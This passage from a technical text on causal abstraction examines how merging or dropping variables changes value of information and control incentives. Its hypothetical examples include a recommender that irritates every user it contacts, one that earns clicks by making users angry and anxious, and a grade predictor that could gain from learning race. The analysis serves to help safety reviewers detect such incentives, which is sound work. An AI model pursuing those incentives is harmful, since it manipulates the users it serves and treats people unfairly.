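Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a stricter requirement. Let f_F^i(x, u) be the result of applying every fine function once, under intervention i, to the values in state x and background context u. The state x can be any combination of values, including one that the model never reaches. Define f_C in the same way for the coarse model. A *soft abstraction* requires

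τ(f_F^i(x, u)) = f_C^{ω(i)}(τ(x), τ_U(u)) for every x, every u and every allowed i.

This makes ω unique and gives a way to translate a policy. For each coarse observation, we choose any fine observation that τ translates into it, apply the fine policy, and translate the resulting decision. The result must be the same whichever fine observation we choose. A fine policy therefore has no coarse counterpart if it responds to two merged observations with decisions that remain distinct in the coarse model. This is the main difficulty when a modeller merges observed values.

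A hard intervention in one model can correspond to a soft intervention in the other. In another of their examples, the fine model adds two binary digits and stores the result as two digits, while the coarse model stores it as a single number. Fixing the last digit of the result at 1 is a hard intervention on the fine model. In the coarse model, the result becomes 2Y₁Y₂ + 1, which still varies with the inputs Y₁ and Y₂. Conversely, doubling an integer is a soft intervention, but a coarse model that records only parity represents it as fixing the value at "even". Similarly, a recommender might choose between two football posts according to the team a user supports. If the coarse model records both posts as "sport", a policy that uses this observation looks like one that ignores it.

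A short calculation from the equation shows that the stricter requirement also excludes some harmless simplifications. The earlier model that drops mood between a post and a click predicts the effect of every policy correctly, but it fails this test because the fine model's function for clicks takes mood as its input. If two variables joined by an arrow are merged, the function for the merged variable may need that variable's own value as an input, which an acyclic model does not allow. Soft abstraction is one way to make expected utilities agree, but VoI can agree without it.

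### A sufficient condition for equal value of information

The following condition is also a derivation from the definitions. Write V_with^F and V_without^F for the best expected utilities in the fine model, and V_with^C and V_without^C for those in the coarse one. VoI is the difference between the two values in each model, so it agrees exactly if

V_with^F = V_with^C and V_without^F = V_without^C.

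The arithmetic is trivial, but the two equalities place substantial demands on an abstraction. For the policies that may use X, they hold if the translation between fine and coarse policies has two properties:

- Every coarse policy is the translation of some fine policy with the same expected utility. The best coarse policy then cannot earn more than the best fine one.
- At least one optimal fine policy has a translation with the same expected utility. The best coarse policy then cannot earn less.

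Both properties must also hold when we consider only policies that ignore X, so a fine policy that ignores X must not map to a coarse policy that uses it. If it did, a result that the agent can achieve without information would appear to depend on information in the coarse model.

The condition requires the coarse model to keep only enough options to reproduce one optimal policy that may use X and one that ignores it. These two policies may rely on different options. For example, someone who knows whether their house will burn down buys either full insurance or none, but someone who doesn't know may prefer cheap partial cover. A modeller who studies only well-informed agents could easily leave partial cover out.

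A policy and its translation must have the same expected utility; preserving the ranking of policies is not enough. A change of units is harmless because if coarse utility is *a* times fine utility plus a constant, with *a* > 0, VoI is multiplied by *a* and keeps its sign. Other changes to payoffs can change whether VoI is positive.

Soft abstraction helps with only part of this. If τ leaves utility unchanged and the coarse model takes its distribution over background contexts from the fine model through τ_U, every allowed policy has the same expected utility as its counterpart in the other model. But the modeller chooses which policies to allow, and could leave out the optimal one.

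Finding a good policy with a coarse model does not show that the model preserves VoI either. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which an agent acts repeatedly as the state of its environment changes. It groups states that share the same causal reasons for satisfying or violating a chosen property. On several standard benchmarks, the resulting small models yielded near-optimal policies for the original problem. This shows that the coarse model supports good decisions with the information the agent has, but VoI also depends on how well the agent could do without some of that information.

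The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two models also have the same VoI if V_with and V_without both rise by the same amount from one model to the other. If the question is only whether VoI is positive, V_with − V_without need only be positive in both models or zero in both.

### Leaving out a safe option

Omitting an option can create VoI. For example, let X again be a fair bit. The agent can bet on 0 or 1, which gives a utility of 1 if the bet matches X and 0 otherwise, or play safe, which always gives 1. An agent that sees X can win every bet, but an agent that sees nothing can get the same utility by playing safe. V_with and V_without are both 1, so X has no VoI.

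If the coarse model leaves out the safe option, an agent that sees X still earns 1, but one that does not see X earns 0.5 on average. VoI is then 0.5, so the abstraction has created an incentive to observe X.

A τ-abstraction can permit this, because its definition does not require the allowed set of interventions to include the agent's best option. The map has to translate every fine state, including those in which the agent plays safe. Suppose τ maps playing safe to a bet on 0 and leaves X, utility and the two bets unchanged. If the agent never plays safe under the default policy, the two models agree in every background context unless an intervention sets the decision to "safe". The modeller can leave those interventions out of the allowed set and keep all the others. Every hard intervention on the coarse model still has a fine counterpart, so the coarse model looks complete.

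This map fails the test for strong abstraction, which covers every fine intervention that has a derived counterpart. Here the counterpart of do(D = safe) is do(D = 0). When X is 1, the two models give different utilities, because playing safe yields 1 and betting on 0 yields 0. Mapping safe to a bet on 1 fails in the same way when X is 0.

However, a different map passes the test. Suppose τ records playing safe as whichever bet matches X. No hard intervention on the coarse model picks out exactly the states in which the bet matches X, so do(D = safe) has no counterpart and the test does not cover it. An intervention that sets D = safe and also fixes X does have a counterpart, which fixes X and the matching bet, and the payoff is 1 in both models. The models also agree under every other hard intervention that has a counterpart. The coarse model is therefore a strong abstraction of the fine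 one, even though its VoI is 0.5 and the fine model's is 0.

This map violates the requirement about information. An agent can follow the policy of always playing safe without knowing X, but the map translates that policy into the coarse policy of betting correctly every time, which requires knowing X.

Constructive abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern define it, rules out both maps. It computes each coarse variable from a separate cluster of fine variables, so if the coarse model keeps X as its own variable, the coarse decision cannot also depend on X. τ must then record playing safe as the same bet every time, and the test fails as before. The second map therefore gives a strong abstraction that is not constructive, and the technical conditions in Beckers and Halpern's conjecture would have to exclude this case.

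### Merging the two bets

A modeller might instead keep the safe option and merge the two bets into a single option called "bet". To give X some value in the fine model, suppose playing safe now gives a utility of 0.8. An agent that sees X gets 1 and an agent that does not gets 0.8, so the VoI of X is 0.2.

The definitions of abstraction rule out merging the two bets as long as the coarse model keeps both X and utility. When X is 1, betting on 0 gives utility 0 and betting on 1 gives utility 1. Both choices translate into "bet" with X equal to 1, and the coarse model cannot assign two utilities to the same choice in the same background context. An exact transformation compares only probabilities, but it also fails if it allows both bets. A bet on 0 wins exactly when X is 0 and a bet on 1 wins exactly when X is 1, so they produce different joint distributions of X and utility, and one coarse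 intervention cannot reproduce both. If the coarse model dropped X, an exact transformation could merge the bets, since each wins half the time. But the coarse model could then no longer represent the VoI of X.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes a similar loss in an insurance example. Companies offer several plans, and the plan affects whether a claim succeeds. After merging two cheap plans, an analyst can still ask about the average effect of choosing a cheap plan, which is a 50% chance of approval. But that chance changes once the analyst knows which company sold the plan, because one company is much more likely to recommend one cheap plan than the other. The coarse model may then need the company's identity to make up for the missing detail about the plan.

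The bets can be repaired in the same way, but the payoff of "bet" then depends on the default policy. If the default policy chooses between the bets at random, "bet" pays 0.5 on average at either value of X, so playing safe is always better and X has no VoI in the coarse model. If the default policy always bets on 0, "bet" pays 1 when X is 0 and nothing when X is 1. An agent that sees X can bet in the first case and play safe in the second, earning 0.9 on average, so VoI is 0.1. Neither figure matches the true VoI of 0.2. The repaired model correctly predicts what happens under the default policy, but it omits the choice between the bets, which is what makes the information valuable.

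### Why an exact abstraction can change the best action

Even a map that keeps every option can change which one is best. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know. In the paper's version, each action is a hard intervention on an SCM, and the reward is one of the SCM's variables. An abstraction translates the actions and rewards of a fine bandit into those of a coarse one.

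The agent observes nothing before it acts, so VoI does not arise. The results concern the part of the sufficient condition about V_without. Zennaro and colleagues also assume that every fine action has a coarse counterpart and vice versa, so the coarse model cannot omit a safe option.

One paper calls an abstraction exact if it passes the main test for an exact transformation on the reward alone. Two counterexamples in the paper prove that, even when an abstraction is exact, the best action in the fine model may correspond to an action that is not the best in the coarse model.

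In one counterexample, both models have treatments 0 and 1, with expected rewards of 0.62 and 0.38 respectively. The map swaps the two treatments and also swaps rewards 0 and 1. It sends the better treatment to the worse one, but the translated distributions still match exactly because it also turns successes into failures. Requiring the map to preserve the order of rewards rules this out.

The other counterexample still holds under that requirement. The possible rewards in the fine model are 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and the coarse model represents the lower two as 0 and the highest as 1.

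| Action | Chance of 1 | Chance of 1.1 | Chance of 1.2 | Expected fine reward | Expected coarse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.115 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.45 |

Treatment 0 is better in the fine model because it often earns 1.1 instead of 1. The coarse model gives 1.1 and 1 the same value, so only how often each treatment earns the top reward matters, and treatment 1 is better. The map preserves the order of individual rewards but not the order of their averages.

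Regrouping payoffs can also create VoI. This can be calculated from the definitions by extending the counterexample to a decision with an observation. Let the observation X be a fair bit. When X is 0, the treatments have the rewards in the table. When X is 1, treatment 0 always earns 1.2 and treatment 1 always earns 1. In the fine model, treatment 0 is best at both values, so X has no VoI. In the coarse model, treatment 1 is better when X is 0, by 0.45 to 0.40, and treatment 0 is better when X is 1, by 1 to 0. An agent that sees X earns 0.725 on average, against 0.70 for an agent that always chooses treatment 0. X therefore has a VoI of 0.025 in the coarse model, even though that model keeps X and both treatments and is a constructive abstraction of the fine model.

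A map can create VoI here only because chance affects the payoffs. If X and the decision determine the payoff, and X is the only observation, a map that preserves the order of payoffs cannot create VoI. X has no VoI exactly when the same option is best at every value of X, and such a map leaves that option at least tied for best. The map can still erase or increase existing VoI. In the betting example with a safe payoff of 0.8, recording 0.8 as 1 makes playing safe as good as winning and reduces VoI from 0.2 to 0. Recording 0.8 as 0 raises VoI to 0.5.

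The best action survives if the abstraction is exact and leaves reward values unchanged, because each action then has the same expected reward as its counterpart. When either condition holds only approximately, the sizes of the two errors limit how far expected rewards can differ.

### What this means for learning

Zennaro and colleagues use regret to measure the harm from a misleading abstraction. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best action. Simple regret is the expected loss from the agent's final choice, and cumulative regret is the total loss over all rounds. The paper compares three ways of using what an agent has learned in the fine bandit to act in the coarse one.

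The simplest algorithm finds the best fine action and then always plays its coarse counterpart. Its simple regret approaches zero if and only if the counterpart is the best coarse action. Otherwise, the agent loses the same amount every round, so cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

An imitation algorithm copies the fine agent's choices round by round but records the rewards it receives in the coarse bandit. It can estimate the coarse rewards without bias as long as the fine agent keeps some chance of trying every action. If the fine agent instead settles on the best fine action, as it does under many learning methods, the imitator's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds if and only if the abstraction preserves the best action. When several fine actions map to the same coarse action, the imitator tries that action often and estimates its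 reward more precisely, but loses more if it is a poor choice. Imitation works best when the abstraction groups the best fine action with others that are nearly as good.

The remaining algorithm transfers estimates of expected reward, uses them to discard unpromising actions, then continues learning in the coarse bandit. It does not need the best action to have the right counterpart, but it does need a rule for translating average rewards. When the fine rewards are 0, 1 and 2, a straight-line rule works well and the algorithm has lower regret than learning from scratch, but when they are 0.4, 0.5 and 10, it does worse. Zennaro and colleagues leave a general guarantee on its regret as an open problem. They also tested their algorithms on an advertising problem based on Adobe data, using a coarse model that simplified the campaigns' purposes and products and ignored when the advertisements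 went out. The algorithms had lower regret there than a standard method that learned only from the coarse bandit.

*Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that transfers information in the opposite direction. The algorithm first experiments in the coarse model, where trials take fewer resources, and discards actions that perform well below the best. It then searches among the fine actions whose counterparts remain. If the abstraction is exact and does not distort rewards, the counterpart of the best fine action is also optimal in the coarse model, so the first stage keeps it as long as its estimates are accurate. In a test on a simulated epidemic, the agent chose one of ten communities to lock down. The coarse model had only four communities and took longer time steps. When the threshold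 for discarding actions was strict enough, 20 trials in the coarse model reduced total regret over 100 rounds in the fine one.

The comparison of expected rewards behind these results depends only on reward distributions, so it also applies if each "action" is a complete policy. A modeller could use it to compare VoI, but would have to check the policies that ignore X separately. In the betting example with a safe payoff of 1, the fine model has nine deterministic policies, since the agent can choose any of three options at each of the two values of X, and three of the nine ignore X. Leaving out the safe option keeps the reward of the best policy overall at 1, but lowers the reward of the best policy that ignores X from 1 to 0.5. An experiment that looked only for the best policy overall would not detect this drop.

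## Value of information when observations are merged or dropped

Merging values of an observation can lower its value of information but never raise it, as long as the decision, the utility and the agent's other observations stay the same. If the coarse model replaces X with f(X), a label that several values of X may share, an agent that sees X can compute the label and follow any policy based on it. It can therefore do at least as well as an agent that sees only the label. V_without is the same in both models, because the agent sees neither X nor its label. The VoI of f(X) is therefore at most the VoI of X, so merging values can remove an incentive to observe but cannot create one.

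### Blackwell's theorem

This argument is the easy half of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) state in terms of garbling in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. An experiment, in Blackwell's sense, is an observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. The agent's utility depends on that state and on its decision. Experiment B is a *garbling* of experiment A if we can reproduce B's probabilities by altering A's result, possibly at random, without looking at the state again. Merging values is a garbling that involves no randomness. According to the theorem, A is at least as useful as B for every utility function and every distribution over states exactly when B is a garbling of A.

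*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original experiment, but proved the converse only for two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) showed that the result holds even if the available actions and the distribution over states are fixed and only the utility function varies.

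Conversely, if merging two values of X loses any information about the state, the merge lowers the agent's best expected utility under some utility function. A modeller who wants to avoid lowering it under any utility function can therefore merge only values that give the same evidence about everything utility might depend on.

The theorem does not rank every pair of simplifications. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. One coarse model records whether X is odd, and another records whether X is at least 2. Each model's label carries one bit of information about X, but neither label is a garbling of the other. The first label helps an agent guess whether X is odd but not whether X is at least 2, and the reverse is true of the second. Labels that carry the same amount of information can therefore differ in value for a given decision. Rauh and colleagues discuss cases where one experiment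 carries at least as much information as another for every distribution over states, but is still worse for some decisions.

### When merging loses nothing

For a single decision problem, a modeller can often discard information without lowering VoI. Let q(x, d) be E[U | do(D = d), X = x], the expected utility of choosing d when X is x, and suppose that the agent has no other observations. Merging a group G of values lowers the best achievable expected utility by

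Σ P(x) · max_d q(x, d) − max_d Σ P(x) · q(x, d), with both sums over x in G.

In the first sum the agent chooses separately at each value, and in the second it makes one choice for the whole group. The loss is zero exactly when a single decision is best at all the values in the group that can occur. If the agent has other observations, this must hold for each combination of their values.

VoI falls by the total loss across all groups. The incentive survives, perhaps in a weaker form, unless this loss equals the original VoI.

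### Merging the values of a cause

The next examples are calculated directly from the definitions, not taken from published sources. Let X again be equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and gets utility 1 if its choice matches the parity of X (0 for even, 1 for odd) and 0 otherwise. Its best expected utility is 0.5 without observing X and 1 when it observes X, so VoI is 0.5.

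Merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 does not reduce VoI, because the same choice is best for both values in each group. Merging only 2 with 3 reduces VoI to 0.25, because the agent has to guess in half of all cases. If the coarse model records only whether X is at least 2, VoI falls to 0, because each label covers one even and one odd number.

An exact transformation permits this last merger if no allowed intervention sets X. The coarse model contains the label, the decision, the utility and a background factor B, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. B is in effect the parity of X, which the coarse model treats as noise. Utility is 1 when the decision matches B. If the default policy ignores X, the coarse model gives the correct joint distribution of label, decision and utility whichever decision we impose on the agent.

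The coarse model is also a τ-abstraction, so requiring agreement in every background context doesn't help. Each value of X corresponds to one combination of label and B, and the two models then produce matching outcomes.

The interventions that set X to 2 and to 3 both translate into setting the label to "at least 2". But an agent that chooses 0 wins when X is 2 and loses when X is 3, and the coarse model cannot produce both results in the same background context. Every published version of constructive abstraction requires the models to agree under these interventions, so the two values cannot be merged.

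This protection extends to any X that affects utility and whose causes affect utility only through X. The agent then learns the same about the payoff of each decision from observing that X is x as from setting X to x. If a constructive abstraction merges two values of X and keeps the decision and utility unchanged, setting X to either value must have the same effect on utility under every decision. The two values therefore have the same q(x, d) for every d, so merging them does not change the VoI of X for an agent with no other observations.

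### Merging the values of a symptom

The protection disappears when X is a symptom of something that affects utility but has no effect on utility itself. Let C and N be independent fair bits, and let X = 2N + C. The agent receives 1 if its decision matches C and 0 otherwise. For example, C could be whether a patient has an infection, and X a blood test with four possible results. X is 0 or 2 when C is 0, and 1 or 3 when C is 1, so an agent that sees X can always match C. Without X, its expected utility is 0.5, so the VoI of X is 0.5.

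Suppose the coarse model keeps C, the decision and the utility, but reduces X to N, which shows only whether X is at least 2. N is independent of C, so observing N has a VoI of 0.

This coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the fine one. We can check this by treating N as a background factor and letting the default policy ignore X. Setting C changes the best decision in the same way in both models and leaves the reduced observation equal to N. Setting X in the fine model, or its reduced version in the coarse model, changes nothing else. Setting the decision has the same effect on utility in both. The models agree in every background context under every combination of these interventions, even though the incentive to observe X has disappeared.

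The coarse graph needs no arrow from C to the reduced observation. Without that arrow, no active path joins the observation to utility, so the graph rules out VoI for it. A reviewer using this graph would correctly conclude that the agent would gain from knowing C, but would miss that the agent could learn C from the test.

The definitions of abstraction constrain what a variable affects but not what it is evidence for. If X affects nothing except the agent's decision, and the default policy ignores X, a constructive abstraction may merge the values of X in any way. In the fitness example, a modeller could replace the step count with its last digit, or even drop it, since the rule that dropped variables may not affect kept ones doesn't restrict a variable without effects. Sensor readings and test results are often variables of this kind.

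### Merging the causes behind a symptom

The value of a symptom also depends on how the coarse model represents its causes. Blackwell's theorem covers changes to the observation, but merging states of the world can make the same observation look more valuable. Rauh and colleagues give an abstract example that can be read as a medical one. A patient is healthy with probability 3/8, mildly ill with probability 3/8 and severely ill with probability 1/4. A test is positive for no healthy patients, two-thirds of mildly ill patients and all severely ill patients. A doctor receives a payoff of 1 for giving a mildly ill patient the mild treatment or a severely ill patient the strong one, and 0 otherwise.

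Without the test, the doctor does best by always giving the mild treatment, which earns 3/8. After a negative result, the mild treatment is still best. After a positive result, the patient is equally likely to be mildly or severely ill, and the treatments are equally good. The doctor loses nothing by ignoring the test, so its VoI is 0.

Suppose a coarse model merges healthy and mildly ill patients into "not severe". The test is positive for one-third of this group, and the mild treatment helps half of it. If the model treats the test result and the mild treatment's success as independent within the group, the mild treatment succeeds half the time after a negative result, as does the strong treatment after a positive one. Following the test then appears to give the doctor an expected utility of 1/2, and the test a VoI of 1/8.

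In the fine model, patients whom the mild treatment would help are more likely to test positive, but the coarse model omits this connection. It therefore gives the wrong joint distribution of test results and utility, and is not an exact transformation. A modeller could repair it by letting the background factors behind the test and the treatment's success depend on each other. VoI would then return to 0, but the model would no longer satisfy the independence assumption behind the standard graphical criteria.

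### Merging two observations into one

Combining whole variables has the opposite effect from merging values, because a pair of variables contains at least as much information as either variable alone. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let the agent receive 1 if its decision equals their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. An agent that sees only A has to guess, because B is equally likely to match A or differ from it. The same is true of an agent that sees only B, so each variable alone has a VoI of 0. An agent that sees both bits always receives 1, instead of 0.5 on average, so the pair has a VoI of 0.5.

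A coarse model that merges A and B into one variable is a constructive abstraction, and it correctly assigns that variable a VoI of 0.5. As with the recommender's opinion node, abstraction creates the verdict if we compare the merged variable with A or B alone, and preserves it if we compare the merged variable with the pair.

The standard definition adds one information link at a time, so checking the fine model's variables individually would miss the value of the pair. Similarly, if two parts of a password are useless without each other, testing each part separately would suggest that an intruder has no reason to look for either. The coarse model shows the pair's value, but a reader might wrongly infer that A alone would help the agent.

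A merged pair always has at least as much VoI as each member, because an agent that sees the pair can ignore either member. The members' separate values do not determine the value of the pair. In the exclusive-or example, each member is worth 0 and the pair is worth 0.5. If A and B are both copies of a bit that the agent must guess, each is worth 0.5 and the pair is also worth 0.5.

### Dropping an observation

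VoI measures what a variable adds to the agent's existing observations, so dropping one of those observations can change the VoI of another variable. In the exclusive-or example, an agent that already sees A would gain 0.5 from seeing B. If the coarse model drops A and treats it as noise, the VoI of B falls to 0.

Dropping an observation can also create VoI. Suppose an agent must guess a fair bit C, O and X are both copies of C, and the agent observes O. Observing X as well adds nothing. If the coarse model leaves out O, X has a VoI of 0.5 in that model.

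In the earlier numerical version of the grade predictor, education has no VoI because it copies high school, which the predictor observes. A model that omits high school could mislead someone, because education then appears to raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, a VoI of 0.3.

The coarse graph also admits VoI for race, which the original graph rules out only because the predictor observes high school. Omitting high school creates a direct arrow from race to education, and the predictor observes nothing on the resulting path to the grade.

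That verdict would be correct if the university actually stopped giving the predictor the high school. Everitt and colleagues consider this redesign when discussing *response incentives*. A variable has a response incentive when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. The redesign removes any response incentive on race, because race can no longer influence the prediction. But the predictor could then benefit from learning race, so the redesign also makes VoI for race possible. The verdict is false if the university leaves the system alone and a modeller merely omits the school from the diagram.

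### Requiring the map to hold for every policy

In the example with two copies of C, strong abstraction allows O to be dropped if the default policy ignores O, because O then affects nothing that the coarse model keeps. O cannot be dropped if the map must hold for every policy. For example, if the policy copies O, setting O to the wrong value changes the decision and the utility, but this corresponds to no intervention in the coarse model.

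The omission fails even if nobody intervenes on O. Copying O always wins without using X, but a coarse policy that ignores X wins only half the time, so it cannot be the translation of the copying policy. The blood-test example fails the same test, because choosing according to whether X is odd always wins in the fine model, and no policy based on N always wins.

However, requiring every fine policy to have a coarse counterpart is too strict to be a general rule for simplifying observations. If the coarse model keeps the agent's choices distinct, this requirement forbids merging any two values that the agent might observe. In the parity example, merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 is harmless, but a fine policy could choose 0 when X is 0 and 1 when X is 2, which no coarse policy can reproduce.

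The earlier sufficient condition for equal VoI is weaker, and the harmless merger meets it because an optimal policy never has to distinguish 0 from 2. But the utility function determines which policies are optimal, so the acceptable level of detail also depends on the utility function.

### Choosing the level of detail by the decision

In *Getting the details just right*, the philosopher David Kinney (2018) defends this dependence as a general view of how much detail a causal explanation should contain. Kinney's example is Smith, a life-insurance agent who wants to know whether a customer smokes. If Smith refuses all smokers, the number of cigarettes a customer smokes is worthless to know, because it would never change the decision. If Smith would insure some light smokers, the number is worth paying for. On this view, an explanation has the right amount of detail for a person when it includes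 everything that person would pay to know and nothing they consider worthless. The formula for the loss from merging gives the same result, since Smith loses nothing by treating all smokers alike exactly when one decision is best for all of them.

Kinney (2019), in *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations*, bases a measure of explanatory depth on the price an agent would pay for information. This measure replaces the idea that matching a cause more closely to its effect makes an explanation more abstract and therefore deeper. Kinney argues that this idea does not hold in general when causes only change the probability of their effects.

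The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall has described a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's interests as a "holy grail" of the field. Kinney doubts it is worth looking for. Blackwell's theorem offers some support for each side. It identifies mergers that are harmless whatever the agent wants, so a modeller doesn't always need to consider interests. But it doesn't rank recording parity against recording whether X is at least 2, so a modeller who has room for only one of them has to consider what the decision is.

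*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) turns the idea into an algorithm. It starts from causal feature learning, Chalupka and colleagues' method for grouping detailed measurements into coarse variables. This method merges two values of a cause if they give every effect the same probability, and two values of an effect if they are equally probable under every setting of the cause. Kinney and Watson object that these rules ignore what the agent cares about, and use smoking and age at death as their example. The last column of the table follows from the utilities they assign to each combination of smoking habit and age at death.

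| Habit | Dies under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| Does not smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

The original method separates the two kinds of smoker because of tiny differences in probability, but merges dying before 50 with dying after 90 because the two outcomes happen to be equally likely for each habit. Kinney and Watson's version merges values of the effect only if they have the same utility under every setting of the cause. It divides values of the cause into those that would maximise expected utility if the agent chose them and those that would not. These rules put all smokers in one group and keep early and late death separate.

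In a test on 10,000 simulated samples, where a hidden factor influenced both cause and effect, the original method merged two values of the cause with expected utilities of 4.50 and 7.50, because both gave the effect the same probabilities. The new method separated them and merged two other values, each with an expected utility of 2.25. In a second test, on 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature data from the equatorial Pacific, the original method found four wind patterns. With a utility function that strongly favoured temperatures near 26°C, the new method picked out only one distinctive pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds that cause El Niño.

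Kinney and Watson also proved that the grouping can begin with observational data. An investigator first merges values of the cause that have the same expected utility when observed, then runs one experiment for each group instead of one for each value. Hidden common causes can make the first step merge values that should stay separate, but only for a set of probability distributions that has zero volume in the space of all possible distributions. Kinney and Watson acknowledge that this is reassuring only if volume is a sensible guide to which distributions occur.

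Their criterion preserves the best expected utility from *setting* the cause, but not necessarily the value of *observing* it. Suppose sun, rain and snow are equally likely, and a walker takes either an umbrella or boots. The walker's utility is 10 in sun with either, 5 in rain with the umbrella and 0 without it, and 5 in snow with the boots and 0 without them. A walker who could set the weather would choose sun, so the criterion merges rain and snow. A walker who observes the exact weather gets an average utility of 20/3, compared with 5 with no information, so VoI is 5/3. After the merge, the walker observes only whether it is sunny, which leaves the average at 5 and reduces VoI to 0.

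The criterion also merges all the inferior options, however much they differ. In the smoking example, a person who cannot quit would be 43 units better off with Marlboro than with another brand, but the coarse variable no longer distinguishes the brands. A version suited to VoI would instead merge two observations when the same decision is best after both, as Smith does with smokers.

Kinney and Watson consider the objection that an algorithm given someone's preferences only returns those preferences and discovers nothing about the world. They reply that scientific discovery always serves goals, including when scientists choose which large-scale states are worth identifying. Incentive analysis also faces a practical difficulty, because checking that a merger preserves VoI requires knowing the best decision at each original value, and a modeller who knows those decisions can calculate VoI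 without the coarse model.

People seem to choose detail in roughly the way Kinney recommends. In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), Kinney and Lombrozo report six studies with 2,364 participants, who generally preferred simpler causal claims but balanced simplicity against lost information. They accepted the loss more readily when the missing information didn't affect a decision they faced. This held both when they judged causal claims and when they produced their own. The results suggest that an analyst's diagram will tend to omit whatever seemed irrelevant to the decision the analyst had in mind.

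A diagram built this way can become unreliable when the objective changes. If a designer first rewards the agent for guessing whether X is at least 2, a diagram that records only that fact loses nothing. If the designer then rewards the agent for guessing whether X is even, the same diagram gives X a VoI of 0, although the true VoI is 0.5. A diagram used to compare incentives under two objectives therefore needs enough detail for both.

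## Control incentives when intermediate variables are merged

If two models give the same joint distribution of X, utility and the agent's other observations under every fixed decision, X has the same VoI in both, but the value of controlling X and the incentive to do so can differ. Everitt and colleagues show this with two influence diagrams that differ only by an arrow from X to utility. The diagrams give the same joint distribution under every policy, but X has positive VoC and an ICI only in the diagram with the arrow.

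A small numerical example, calculated from the definitions, shows why. Let D be 0 or 1, and let X, which can be 0, 1 or 2, copy D. Utility equals X in the chain model and D in the fork model. In both models, D, X and utility are equal whatever the agent chooses, and the best choice is 1. In the chain model, giving X the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0, so X has an ICI. Setting X to 2 raises utility from 1 to 2, so X also has a VoC of 1. Neither change affects utility in the fork model.

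If the only allowed interventions are on D, each model is a τ-abstraction of the other under a map that leaves every state unchanged. The models differ only when someone sets X directly. Everitt and colleagues point out that both diagrams count as descriptions of the same situation under older definitions of a causal influence diagram, which is why incentive analysis needs a stricter definition. A comparison of control incentives has to cover interventions on the variable in question as well as policies, and even then merging variables can change the conclusion.

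### Effects that cancel

The next two examples also follow from the definitions and do not come from a published source. Suppose a recommender decides whether to send a notification (D = 1) or not (D = 0). A notification makes the user interested (M₁ = 1) and also irritated (M₂ = 1). Without one, both variables are 0. Utility is

U = M₁ − M₂ + 0.1D.

Interest and irritation cancel, so the utility is 0.1 if the notification is sent and 0 if it is not. The only optimal policy is to send it. The table gives the utility when we keep this policy but reset one or both variables to the values they would have had without a notification.

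| Variable reset | Utility after reset | ICI | VoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, M₁ | −0.9 | yes | 0.9 |
| Irritation, M₂ | 1.1 | yes | 1.0 |
| Both together | 0.1 | no | 1.0 |

The agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on irritation even though its utility would be higher if its notifications irritated no one. The definition requires only that the agent's influence on a variable raises or lowers its utility.

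A coarse model can keep D and U but replace M₁ and M₂ with their difference, N = M₁ − M₂. N is 0 whatever the agent does, so resetting it to the value it would take under a different decision changes nothing, and N has no instrumental control incentive (ICI). Its value of control (VoC) is 1.0, because an agent that could set N to 1 would earn 1.1 instead of 0.1.

This coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the fine one, with clusters D, (M₁, M₂) and U. Fixing both M₁ and M₂ corresponds to fixing N at their difference. Fixing only M₁ or only M₂ has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it rules out one value of N and leaves two open. The remaining interventions fix D, U or both, with or without the pair, and have the same effect in both models. Beckers and Halpern warn against adding variables together when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. That problem doesn't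 arise with the difference here, because the settings (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both give N = 0, also give the same utility for each decision.

The coarse model therefore omits the ICIs on interest and irritation without making any error about the system. It is also correct about the pair, which has no ICI in the fine model either. But it would be a poor choice for a reviewer who worries about irritated users. The system irritates every user it contacts, yet the coarse graph needs no arrow from D to N and so rules out an ICI on N, the only variable that reflects irritation. The VoC of 1.0 is a useful warning because it means the agent would gain from a way to change N, such as a notification that interests people without irritating them.

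### Two routes to the same result

Merging variables can also create an ICI. Suppose a post makes a user both angry and anxious, and either feeling alone is enough to make them click. In symbols, M₁ = D, M₂ = D, and U is 1 if M₁ or M₂ is 1. The best choice is D = 1, which gives U = 1.

If we reset anger to 0, anxiety still produces the click, and if we reset anxiety, anger does, so neither variable has an instrumental control incentive (ICI). Resetting both removes the click, so the pair has one. A coarse model that merges them into a single variable, "upset", gives that variable an ICI. The coarse model is more useful for safety here, because a reviewer who tested the fine model one feeling at a time would find no incentive to influence either, although the system gets all its clicks by upsetting people.

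The fine *graph* would not mislead the reviewer in this way, because it contains a directed path from the decision to utility through each feeling and so admits an ICI on both. Merging therefore creates an incentive in the model that the fine graph already admitted. VoC does not help the reviewer, because the agent already gets the maximum utility and would gain nothing from more control over either feeling or the pair.

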